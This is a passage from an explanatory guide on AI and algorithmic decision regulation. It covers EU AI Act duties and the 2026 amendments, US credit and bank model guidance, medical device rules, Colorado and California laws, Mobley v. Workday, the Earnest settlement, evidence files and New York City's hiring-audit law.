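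| US credit rules (Regulation B) | Lenders | No disparate impact test since 21 July 2026 |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Issued in April 2026; not enforceable |
| US medical device law | Manufacturers | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California employment regulations | Employers and their agents | In force since 1 October 2025 |
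| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Apply from 1 January 2027 |

### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. One group of high-risk systems is products that already need assessment by an outside body, such as many medical devices, and the AI safety components of those products. The other is a list of stand-alone uses, including targeting job ads, selecting applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness. A language model that drafts letters is usually outside both groups, but a service sold for ranking job applicants is on the list.

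A system on the AI Act's high-risk list doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning before launch, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. Ranking applicants by their predicted performance is profiling, so most hiring tools will remain high-risk.

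### What providers have to do

A provider must identify the risks of using its system as intended, and estimate those that could arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the invented eye-disease system, a risk of intended use would be missing disease in an adult with diabetes, and a foreseeable misuse would be a nurse using a phone camera. The provider must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the software could reject phone pictures, a warning in the manual would probably not be enough.

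The clause on adopting safety measures, however, refers to the risks of intended use and doesn't mention misuse, so a provider might argue that it has to evaluate the risk from phone pictures but need not reduce it. That argument looks weak, because the rules on human oversight and instructions both expressly cover foreseeable misuse. The law more clearly limits providers' responsibility to risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so they aren't responsible for a clinic's shortage of eye specialists.

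The Act's data rules come close to requiring providers to audit a system's target. Providers must examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer that used health spending as a measure of need would have to state and defend that assumption. The Act doesn't specify which targets are acceptable, so a regulator would have to judge the defence.

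The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must consider the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where people will use the system. This brings the system's intended purpose closer to the conditions it was validated for. A provider with data from only two specialist cancer centres would struggle to justify selling its model to every hospital in Europe.

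The Act requires a system to be accurate enough for its purpose but sets no minimum accuracy. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The instructions must state the accuracy that deployers can expect, what could reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A fixed minimum, such as an AUROC of 0.8, would have been easier to enforce but would have had little scientific basis. Without one, providers and regulators can disagree about what is accurate enough.

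Human oversight must be possible in practice. The people responsible need to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, and be able to override its output or stop it. For remote face recognition, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law may waive this for policing, border control, migration and asylum. Rite Aid's practice of telling an employee to approach a customer after a single alert would break this rule.

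### What deployers owe

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

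Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers of the listed systems must also tell people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

The EU AI Act doesn't expressly require deployers to measure a system's accuracy on their own patients or applicants. The closest duties are to check inputs and monitor the system's operation. A hospital could probably comply without running a silent test, provided it followed the provider's instructions and watched for problems. A buyer that wants local validation should write it into the contract or persuade the provider to include it in the instructions, which deployers must follow.

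Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for oversight and what they will do if harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. The duty covers only the listed stand-alone uses, so a public hospital wouldn't have to do an assessment for a sepsis alarm that was high-risk solely because it was a medical device.

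### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule on changes of purpose expressly covers general-purpose chatbots. For example, an employer that buys a chatbot to help staff write emails, then sets it up to rank job applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then needs a risk management process, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

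The employer would find it difficult to produce these without the chatbot company's help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires an original provider to supply sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. National authorities will be able to fine companies that refuse. But a company that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one has none of these duties. A sentence in the chatbot's terms could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

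The AI Act is less clear about what happens when a deployer finds a new use for a system that is already high-risk. A "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies the purpose the provider had it assessed for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats these two kinds of change separately.

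Suppose the eye clinic starts sorting the specialist's waiting list by score. Nobody has altered the software, so arguably nobody has changed the system, and the clinic is simply a deployer ignoring the system's instructions. Alternatively, the new purpose alone could make it a new system. The first reading fits the definition better, because the definition begins with "a change to an AI system". The clinic has breached its duties on either reading.

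### The postponed dates and the systems that escape them

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place, which would have made compliance more expensive. The delay covers the requirements for design and testing, deployers' duties, and the rule on becoming a provider.

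Some parts of the Act have applied since 2 February 2025, including most of its bans and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy. The amendment weakened the literacy duty, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

A system already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to systems of its kind comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The date that matters is when the provider first sold that type and model, even if a particular customer bought it later. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but there is no such deadline for systems sold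 to private employers.

This exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which is a poor incentive for models prone to drift. Its effect will depend largely on whether regulators treat routine retraining as a significant change in design.

Organisations must still comply with other laws during the postponement. The Dutch and French decisions on Meta's job ads, for example, rested on equality law, which applies whether or not the AI Act does.

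### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law prohibits organisations from processing data on people's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. This makes it hard for an employer to check whether its hiring tool rejects more applicants from ethnic minorities, because the employer would need to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. The prohibition doesn't cover data on a person's sex.

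The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. Since 27 July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended the permission to deployers, and to providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. The employer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the data, protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes, record why the data were necessary, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

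The conditions also bar other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Read literally, they would stop an employer from giving applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, even if the auditor could test the model more independently than the employer. The auditor might instead have to send its test code to the employer and receive only the totals.

Article 4a is only a permission for deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category. It expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have one once their part of the Act applies, so the permission gives them time to prepare.

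### Disparate impact leaves the US credit rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. From 1977 Regulation B recognised disparate impact in credit under the name "effects test". Under the official commentary, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact. This test gave lenders one of their main reasons to look for less discriminatory models.

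On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued a rule that removed the disparate-impact test, effective 21 July. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the bureau presents the change as clarifying what the statute already requires.

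The bureau's argument depends on the statute's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because that Act refers to the consequences of an action as well as its motive. The credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but has no similar phrase about consequences, so the bureau reads it as covering only disparate treatment. Disparate treatment still includes using a neutral criterion as a proxy in order to disadvantage a group. Under this reading, a lender that chose postcodes to keep out Black applicants would break the law, but one that chose them because they predicted default would not, even if the approval rates were the same.

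Supporters of the rule say the effects test left lenders uncertain. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* argues that removing the test will reduce that uncertainty and avoid discouraging innovative and inclusive credit programmes.

Opponents say that the bureau has misread the law. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, cites 50 years of support for the test from Congress, courts and regulators. The previous version of Regulation B stated that the Act's legislative history showed that Congress intended to include the test. NCLC also links the change to an April 2025 presidential order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

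The dispute is partly about how to read statutes. The bureau gives most weight to the words Congress passed, while its opponents give more weight to what Congress said it was doing and how everyone understood the law afterwards. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have had to interpret such statutes without deferring to the agency.

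Civil rights groups are challenging the rule in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 27 May in a federal court in Washington. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI and argue that the bureau exceeded its authority. The two companies help lenders test for discrimination, so they stand to lose business if lenders stop testing.

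In the meantime, a rejected borrower can still sue and ask a court to find that the statute covers effects. But such a claim is much harder to win because the statute protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act despite the rule, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes, so mortgage lenders still have reason to test their models. State law can also apply, as in Massachusetts's settlement with the student lender Earnest. The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and other lending in states without such protection.

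### The bank regulators' guidance on models

Five days before the credit rule, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Much of its advice is sound. It says that development should begin with a clear statement of purpose, and that even an accurate model can be high-risk if people misapply it. It also says that a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider analysing the new use and reviewing its controls.

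Suppose a manager wants to set credit limits using a model the bank built to predict which customers will miss a credit-card payment. Under the guidance, the bank would ask whether the model can also predict how customers behave when their limits change. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and senior enough to get the model changed. The bank would be expected to understand and validate the model even if it had bought it from a supplier that kept the code secret.

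But the guidance creates no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It allows a bank to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, in which case the bank should pay extra attention to the model's limits.

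SR 26-2 also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one group may cost a bank little, since the bank can lend to other people. The guidance would therefore give the bank only a weak reason to look for such mistakes, and the credit rule has removed a stronger reason. The OCC, one of the three regulators, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

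SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers a conventional model that a bank uses to score applicants, but not a language model used for the same purpose. The Federal Reserve says banks should still use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, which could lead to guidance on these systems.

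### Medical software and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, like other devices, according to its intended use. The agency determines that use from the manufacturer's objective intent, as shown by labels, advertising and statements by the manufacturer's representatives. If a company obtains clearance for software that detects bleeding on adults' brain scans, then advertises it for children, it has created a new intended use and may need a new clearance.

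The EU AI Act goes further than US law on misuse, requiring providers to consider foreseeable misuse even if they never encourage it. Under an FDA regulation amended in 2021, a device does not acquire a new intended use solely because its manufacturer knows that doctors use it for something else. US law also generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device off-label for their own patients. The hospital that runs an adult brain-scan tool on a 15-year-old would therefore usually be making a medical decision and not breaking device law, though it could still be liable for negligence.

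A significant change to a device normally requires a new FDA review. But since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers seek approval for a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes future changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

For the eye-disease system, a plan might cover adding a third camera model. The manufacturer could commit to testing the updated software on 1,000 new patients and releasing it only if sensitivity stayed above 90% overall and in each main ethnic group. If the update passed, the manufacturer could release it without another submission. The plan couldn't cover turning the system into a tool for ranking the waiting list, because changes must stay within the intended use.

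Similarly, under the AI Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. Under both sets of rules, the provider can update a model more quickly if it decides beforehand what would count as a bad update.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important matters. It would also have required deployers to have a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189 before those duties took effect.

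The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must also tell people when automated technology plays a material part in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, but SB 26-189 doesn't require a company to check whether its system breaks them.

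California still puts more pressure on employers to test their hiring systems for bias. Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems that screen, rank or recommend applicants. The regulations don't require testing, but when an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years.

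Separate privacy regulations apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in significant decisions. People will have the right to be notified, to be told how the system reached its result and, in many cases, to opt out. An employer can refuse to let someone opt out of a hiring tool if certain conditions are met, including that the tool works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relied on this exception would need test results to defend it, even though this is a disclosure law.

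### Mobley v. Workday

An employer that uses a supplier's software to reject applicants may not know how the software works, and the supplier may say that it did not make the decision. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether the supplier can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

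Workday argued that it only supplies software and that employers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main disparate impact claims continue, because US employment law covers an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role, rejecting applicants, to Workday. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, which applies criteria that the employer sets and doesn't recommend anyone. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

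In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join. Workday had said employers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and other courts need not follow them.

The agency argument still gives suppliers a reason to test. A supplier that serves thousands of employers can compare selection rates across far more applicants than any one employer could, and one flawed model can affect all of those applicants. California's employment regulations take a similar approach by defining an employer's agent broadly enough to include companies that screen applicants with automated systems. The strongest argument against extending liability to suppliers is that they don't control everything that affects selection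 rates. An employer might cause most of the gap in those rates by setting an unnecessary degree requirement. A court would therefore need to know who chose each criterion, so both companies have good reason to record it.

### Whether to require testing or explanation

The AI Act requires organisations to look for harm and prevent it, as Colorado's abandoned law would have. Colorado's replacement law relies mainly on telling people about a decision and letting them challenge it. US credit law has moved in the same direction. Lenders must still give refused applicants specific reasons, but Regulation B no longer holds them liable for the overall effect of their decisions.

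The argument for explanation is that it helps the person affected. Suppose the invented lender from earlier refuses a woman in group B because its records show that she moved last month. If she has lived at the same address for six years, a letter giving that reason lets her correct the mistake, which a test of approval rates would not have found. A regulator can also check fairly easily whether a company sent the letter.

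Duties to prevent discrimination are harder to define. A lender usually can't equalise every measure at once, so if a law requires "reasonable care" but doesn't specify a measure, the lender can't be sure whether it has complied. Small companies may find testing expensive, and any company may fear that its test results will become evidence against it. Colorado's 2024 law tried to deal with this by presuming that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the required steps, but companies still objected to the burden.

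Explanations are also limited in a more basic way, because nobody can see a group pattern from one letter. Every letter from the invented lender could give a true reason without showing that the lender refuses reliable borrowers in group B far more often than those in group A. Women who never saw Meta's job ads wouldn't receive a letter at all, because no employer had made a decision about them. To detect harms like these, someone has to collect and compare the results.

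There is also some evidence that companies test for what the law holds them responsible for. The lenders that Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed mostly checked race and sex, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. If lenders tested mainly because of legal pressure, they should test credit-card and car-loan models less now that the effects test is gone. If they also test to find good customers they would otherwise refuse, the decline should be smaller.

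California's employment rules are a compromise. They let the employer choose how to test a system, but the quality of that testing matters in court. This encourages good testing only where applicants can sue over a system's effects. It is now doubtful whether they can do so under federal credit law, so a lender has much less to gain from a good test.

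## Assembling the evidence a regulator will examine

A regulator investigating a decision years later may ask an organisation to show which model it used, how it tested the model and who approved it. Earnest, a US student lender, faced such an investigation in Massachusetts. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that Earnest would pay $2.5 million and change how it manages its models. The office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, lists the allegations, which Earnest denies and no court has ruled on.

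### What Massachusetts alleged

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used inputs and weights chosen by hand. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, a US government figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. Applicants could therefore lose points because of where they had studied, whatever their own finances. The attorney general alleged that the input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, affecting both approvals and loan terms.

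Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected non-citizens who didn't have a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. It rejected them before they had submitted a full application, so it never assessed whether they could repay.

According to the allegations, Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. It also designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce decisions from the refinancing business, so any bias in those decisions could carry over.

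Earnest had written controls. One policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from a model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, individual loan staff could override the model, and Earnest had no procedure for recording their reasons. Another required the compliance officer to receive a certificate that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received a written certificate.

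The refusal letters had a similar weakness. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times left out education inputs the models used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later introduced software to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed, leaving an employee to explain the refusal without knowing why the model had made it.

### What Earnest must now keep

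Earnest must inventory its lending models at least once a year. For each one, it must record the algorithm used in training, the training and test data, the parameters in use, the dates when the model was active and the results of fair lending tests. It needs a similar inventory of its automatic rejection rules, including their thresholds.

Under its settlement, Earnest must test its models and rules for fair lending every year and define events that require an extra test. The suggested events are a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, and a change in regulators' guidance or industry practice.

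For each application, the company must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff or software used the prediction, the decision and any price offered. If the applicant took the loan, the company must also keep the repayment history. It must keep documentation of each lending decision for four years.

Suppose a reviewer wants to check a letter that refused someone because of "insufficient income". The inventory identifies the model in use when the decision was made, and the application record gives the inputs and the score. The reviewer can run the model again with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the letter probably gave the wrong reason. Earnest must now have methods to check that every reason in every refusal letter is accurate, and to ensure that it uses interpretable models.

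The settlement also requires an oversight team with a named chair, and a way for anyone at Earnest to report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions. Earnest must review its own compliance within 180 days, fix any problems within another 90, and report to the attorney general within 60 days of finishing. It must then file three more annual reports, and the attorney general can ask for raw data on Massachusetts consumers.

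These records still leave gaps. The list of data to keep for each application doesn't include race or sex, so a tester may have to estimate them. The selective labels problem also remains, because refused applicants have no repayment history with Earnest. Earnest is allowed, but not required, to hire an outside reviewer.

### How Annex IV differs

The EU AI Act also lists the records required for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* begins with the system's intended purpose, its provider, its version and how it relates to earlier ones, and the hardware and software it works with. According to Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers drafting manuals*, the provider must also describe its main design choices and assumptions, the system's limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight and why its performance measures are suitable.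 The documentation must cover risks, including discrimination, and changes over the system's lifetime. Providers must keep it for ten years.

Annex IV is better for finding out why a developer built a system a certain way. Earnest's inventory doesn't have to state each model's purpose, although the company must document decisions when it develops new models. The settlement is more useful for finding out what happened to a particular person. A provider with excellent technical documentation could still be unable to explain a particular refusal, because the application records belong to the lender that used its system. An organisation that builds and uses its own system needs both kinds of record.

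Smaller companies can use a simplified form of the EU documentation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the 2026 amendments extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A small supplier's hiring tool may still screen a very large number of applicants, so a buyer may want more than the simplified form.

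### What belongs in the file

An evidence file is the set of records an organisation keeps to show how it designed, tested, limited and monitored a system. The table lists the main controls.

| Control | Question it answers | Record that proves it | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Why does the model predict this outcome? | A dated comparison of possible targets, with reasons | The comparison dates from after launch and mentions no alternatives |
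| Limits of use | Which people, inputs and decisions is it for? | The current statement and a monthly count of out-of-scope uses | Nobody has counted |
| Group tests | Do some groups fare worse? | Results and sample sizes by group, including people whose group is unknown | The report says "passed" but omits most applicants |
| Local test | Does it work here? | A report naming the version, dates, patients and threshold | The only results come from the supplier |
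| Approval of changes | Who allowed this new input or use? | A signed decision that refers to a particular test | The policy requires certificates, but there are none |
| Human review | Can staff overrule the system? | Overrides, with reasons and later outcomes | Staff never disagree with it, or never say why |
| Reasons for refusal | Why did this person get this result? | The inputs, score and letter for that case | The menu of reasons omits inputs the model uses |
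| Complaints | What happens when someone reports a problem? | The report, the investigation and the reply | Test complaints never reach the right team |
| Monitoring | Does it still work? | Results compared with preset triggers, and any action taken | Results cross a trigger and nothing happens |

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. If staff rarely overrule a system, for example, it may be because the system is accurate. A reviewer can check by asking staff to assess a few cases without seeing the system's scores.

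### An invented file for an eye clinic

Suppose the clinic with the eye-disease system opened its file in January 2026. The entries might be as follows.

1. **Target, 12 January.** The supplier trained the model on specialists' gradings of retinal photographs. It had considered using records of past treatment, but these would have missed patients who never reached a specialist. The clinic's doctors agree that the gradings suit the referral decision.

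2. **Intended use, 2 February.** The clinic will use the system to decide whether adults with diabetes need a specialist appointment. The statement allows two camera models, A and B.

3. **Test criteria, 9 February.** Before seeing any local results, the clinic decides that the system must flag at least 85% of patients with the disease, overall and with each camera.

4. **Silent test, March to August.** Version 2.1 scores 2,400 patients, and specialists grade all their photographs without seeing the scores. The specialists find the disease in 200 patients, of whom the system flagged 178, or 89%. It flagged 112 of 120 with camera A (93%) and 66 of 80 with camera B (82.5%).

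5. **Approval, 14 September.** Camera B has missed the 85% requirement, so the clinical safety lead approves the system for camera A only. Specialists will continue to grade all photographs from camera B. The clinic amends the statement of intended use and trains its staff on the change.

6. **Monitoring report, 1 December.** Staff have used the system 800 times since approval, including 24 out-of-scope uses. That is 3%, below the clinic's 5% limit for suspending the system. The supplier installed version 2.2 on 9 November, and the clinic hasn't tested it yet.

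The fifth entry is the best evidence that someone used the file, because it shows that the clinic changed what it did in response to an unfavourable test result. The sixth records a problem the clinic still has to deal with.

### Tracing "works for our patients"

Suppose the clinic's website says that the system "works for our patients". A reviewer would first ask the clinic to restate this as a claim that a test could contradict, such as "the system flags at least 85% of our patients who have diabetic eye disease". The silent test seems to support that claim, because the system flagged 178 of 200 such patients (89%).

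The reviewer then picks 30 patients at random from the test and compares the results table with the original photographs, scores and gradings. This could reveal copying errors, or gradings that someone changed after seeing the scores.

Next, the reviewer compares the number of patients tested with the number who attended. The clinic's appointment records list 2,760 eligible patients, but the test left out 360 whose photographs the system had rejected as too poor to score. The clinic had arranged for specialists to examine these patients, and they found the disease in 40 of them. With these patients included, the system flagged 178 of the 240 patients with the disease, or 74%.

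Finally, the reviewer checks whether the tested system is the one in use. The test covered version 2.1 and both cameras, but the clinic now uses version 2.2 and camera A. The clinic has no local evidence about version 2.2. It can say only that version 2.1 flagged 93% of patients with the disease when the system could score their photographs from camera A.

The clinic kept the photographs and gradings, so it can run version 2.2 on the same patients without waiting another six months. The test is fair as long as the supplier didn't use those photographs to develop the update.

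Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar exercise, which they call a Validity Case. In their hiring example, an employer has a model that predicts whether people will stay in a job for a year. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. The employer is claiming that the model can predict who will stay, that leaving early shows a lack of diligence, and that rejecting low scorers would improve recruitment. Accurate predictions would support only the first claim.

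The employer would have to stop describing low scorers as lacking diligence, and couldn't reject people automatically until it had evidence about the whole applicant pool and the effects of the policy. If later evidence contradicted a claim the employer had relied on, the employer would have to suspend the use based on that claim and reconsider past decisions.

### When the supplier withholds its data and code

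Many buyers have to assemble evidence about a system they can't inspect. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied what suppliers tell US state and local governments. They analysed 39 completed copies of a form from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. The form has 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance.

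Suppliers were most informative about what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. Twenty-two forms contained little or no useful information about training data. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", from which a buyer can learn very little without a description of the test.

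Some suppliers feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't have the information themselves. The forms also served as advertising, since the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable register. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the form to start a conversation and adding independent audits, pilots or tests. For example, if a supplier says it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask what the reviewers check and how often they overrule the system.

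A buyer can get a good deal of evidence without the code or training data. It can ask for scores on its own past cases and compare them with outcomes, as in the equal-score test and the silent test. It can also ask for:

- the version number, and notice before any update
- a list of the inputs
- the number of people in each test, where they came from and how many the supplier excluded
- results by group, with confidence intervals
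- known failures, and contact details for other customers.

A supplier that won't publish its full test report might show it to the buyer, or to a reviewer both sides trust, under a confidentiality agreement. If the supplier refuses everything, including a trial on the buyer's own cases, the buyer has no basis for claiming that the system works for its patients or applicants. The buyer should then record its requests and the supplier's refusals in the file, and should probably choose another product.

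Testing a model from outside can show that it treats two groups differently without showing why, and a few thousand test cases may not reveal rare failures.

### How independent the reviewer should be

A developer's colleagues understand the system and can usually see its data, but they may be reluctant to delay a launch. An outside reviewer has less to lose by reporting problems but may not get enough access to find them. Mukundan and colleagues recommend independent review when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed or the organisation's incentives make an internal review hard to trust. By that standard, someone outside the development team could review an appointment reminder, while a tool that rejects job applicants needs a reviewer from outside both the employer and the supplier.

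Definitions of independence differ. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include another department of the same company. New York City's hiring law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. But the employer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year.

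Access matters as much as independence. The grading scale that Kim and colleagues propose includes "inadequate access to perform the evaluation" as a possible overall result. This is useful because a reviewer limited to pass or fail may pass a system after seeing too little of it.

### What happened in New York

New York City has the longest record of requiring such audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, it compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no limit on the gap between groups.

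For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job pages of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one be covered, and each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit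 is a breach. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios (each group's rate divided by the highest group's) below the four-fifths mark of 0.8. But in a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because it could help someone sue them.

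*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, though one audit can contain many ratios. Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave those applicants out of the calculations.

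To see how much this matters, suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.90. But there are also 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If x is the number of unknown applicants and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x).

If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be between 45/150 (30%) and 95/150 (63%). With the men's rate still at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

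Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers can also pool their data, so an audit on one employer's website may include few or none of that employer's applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

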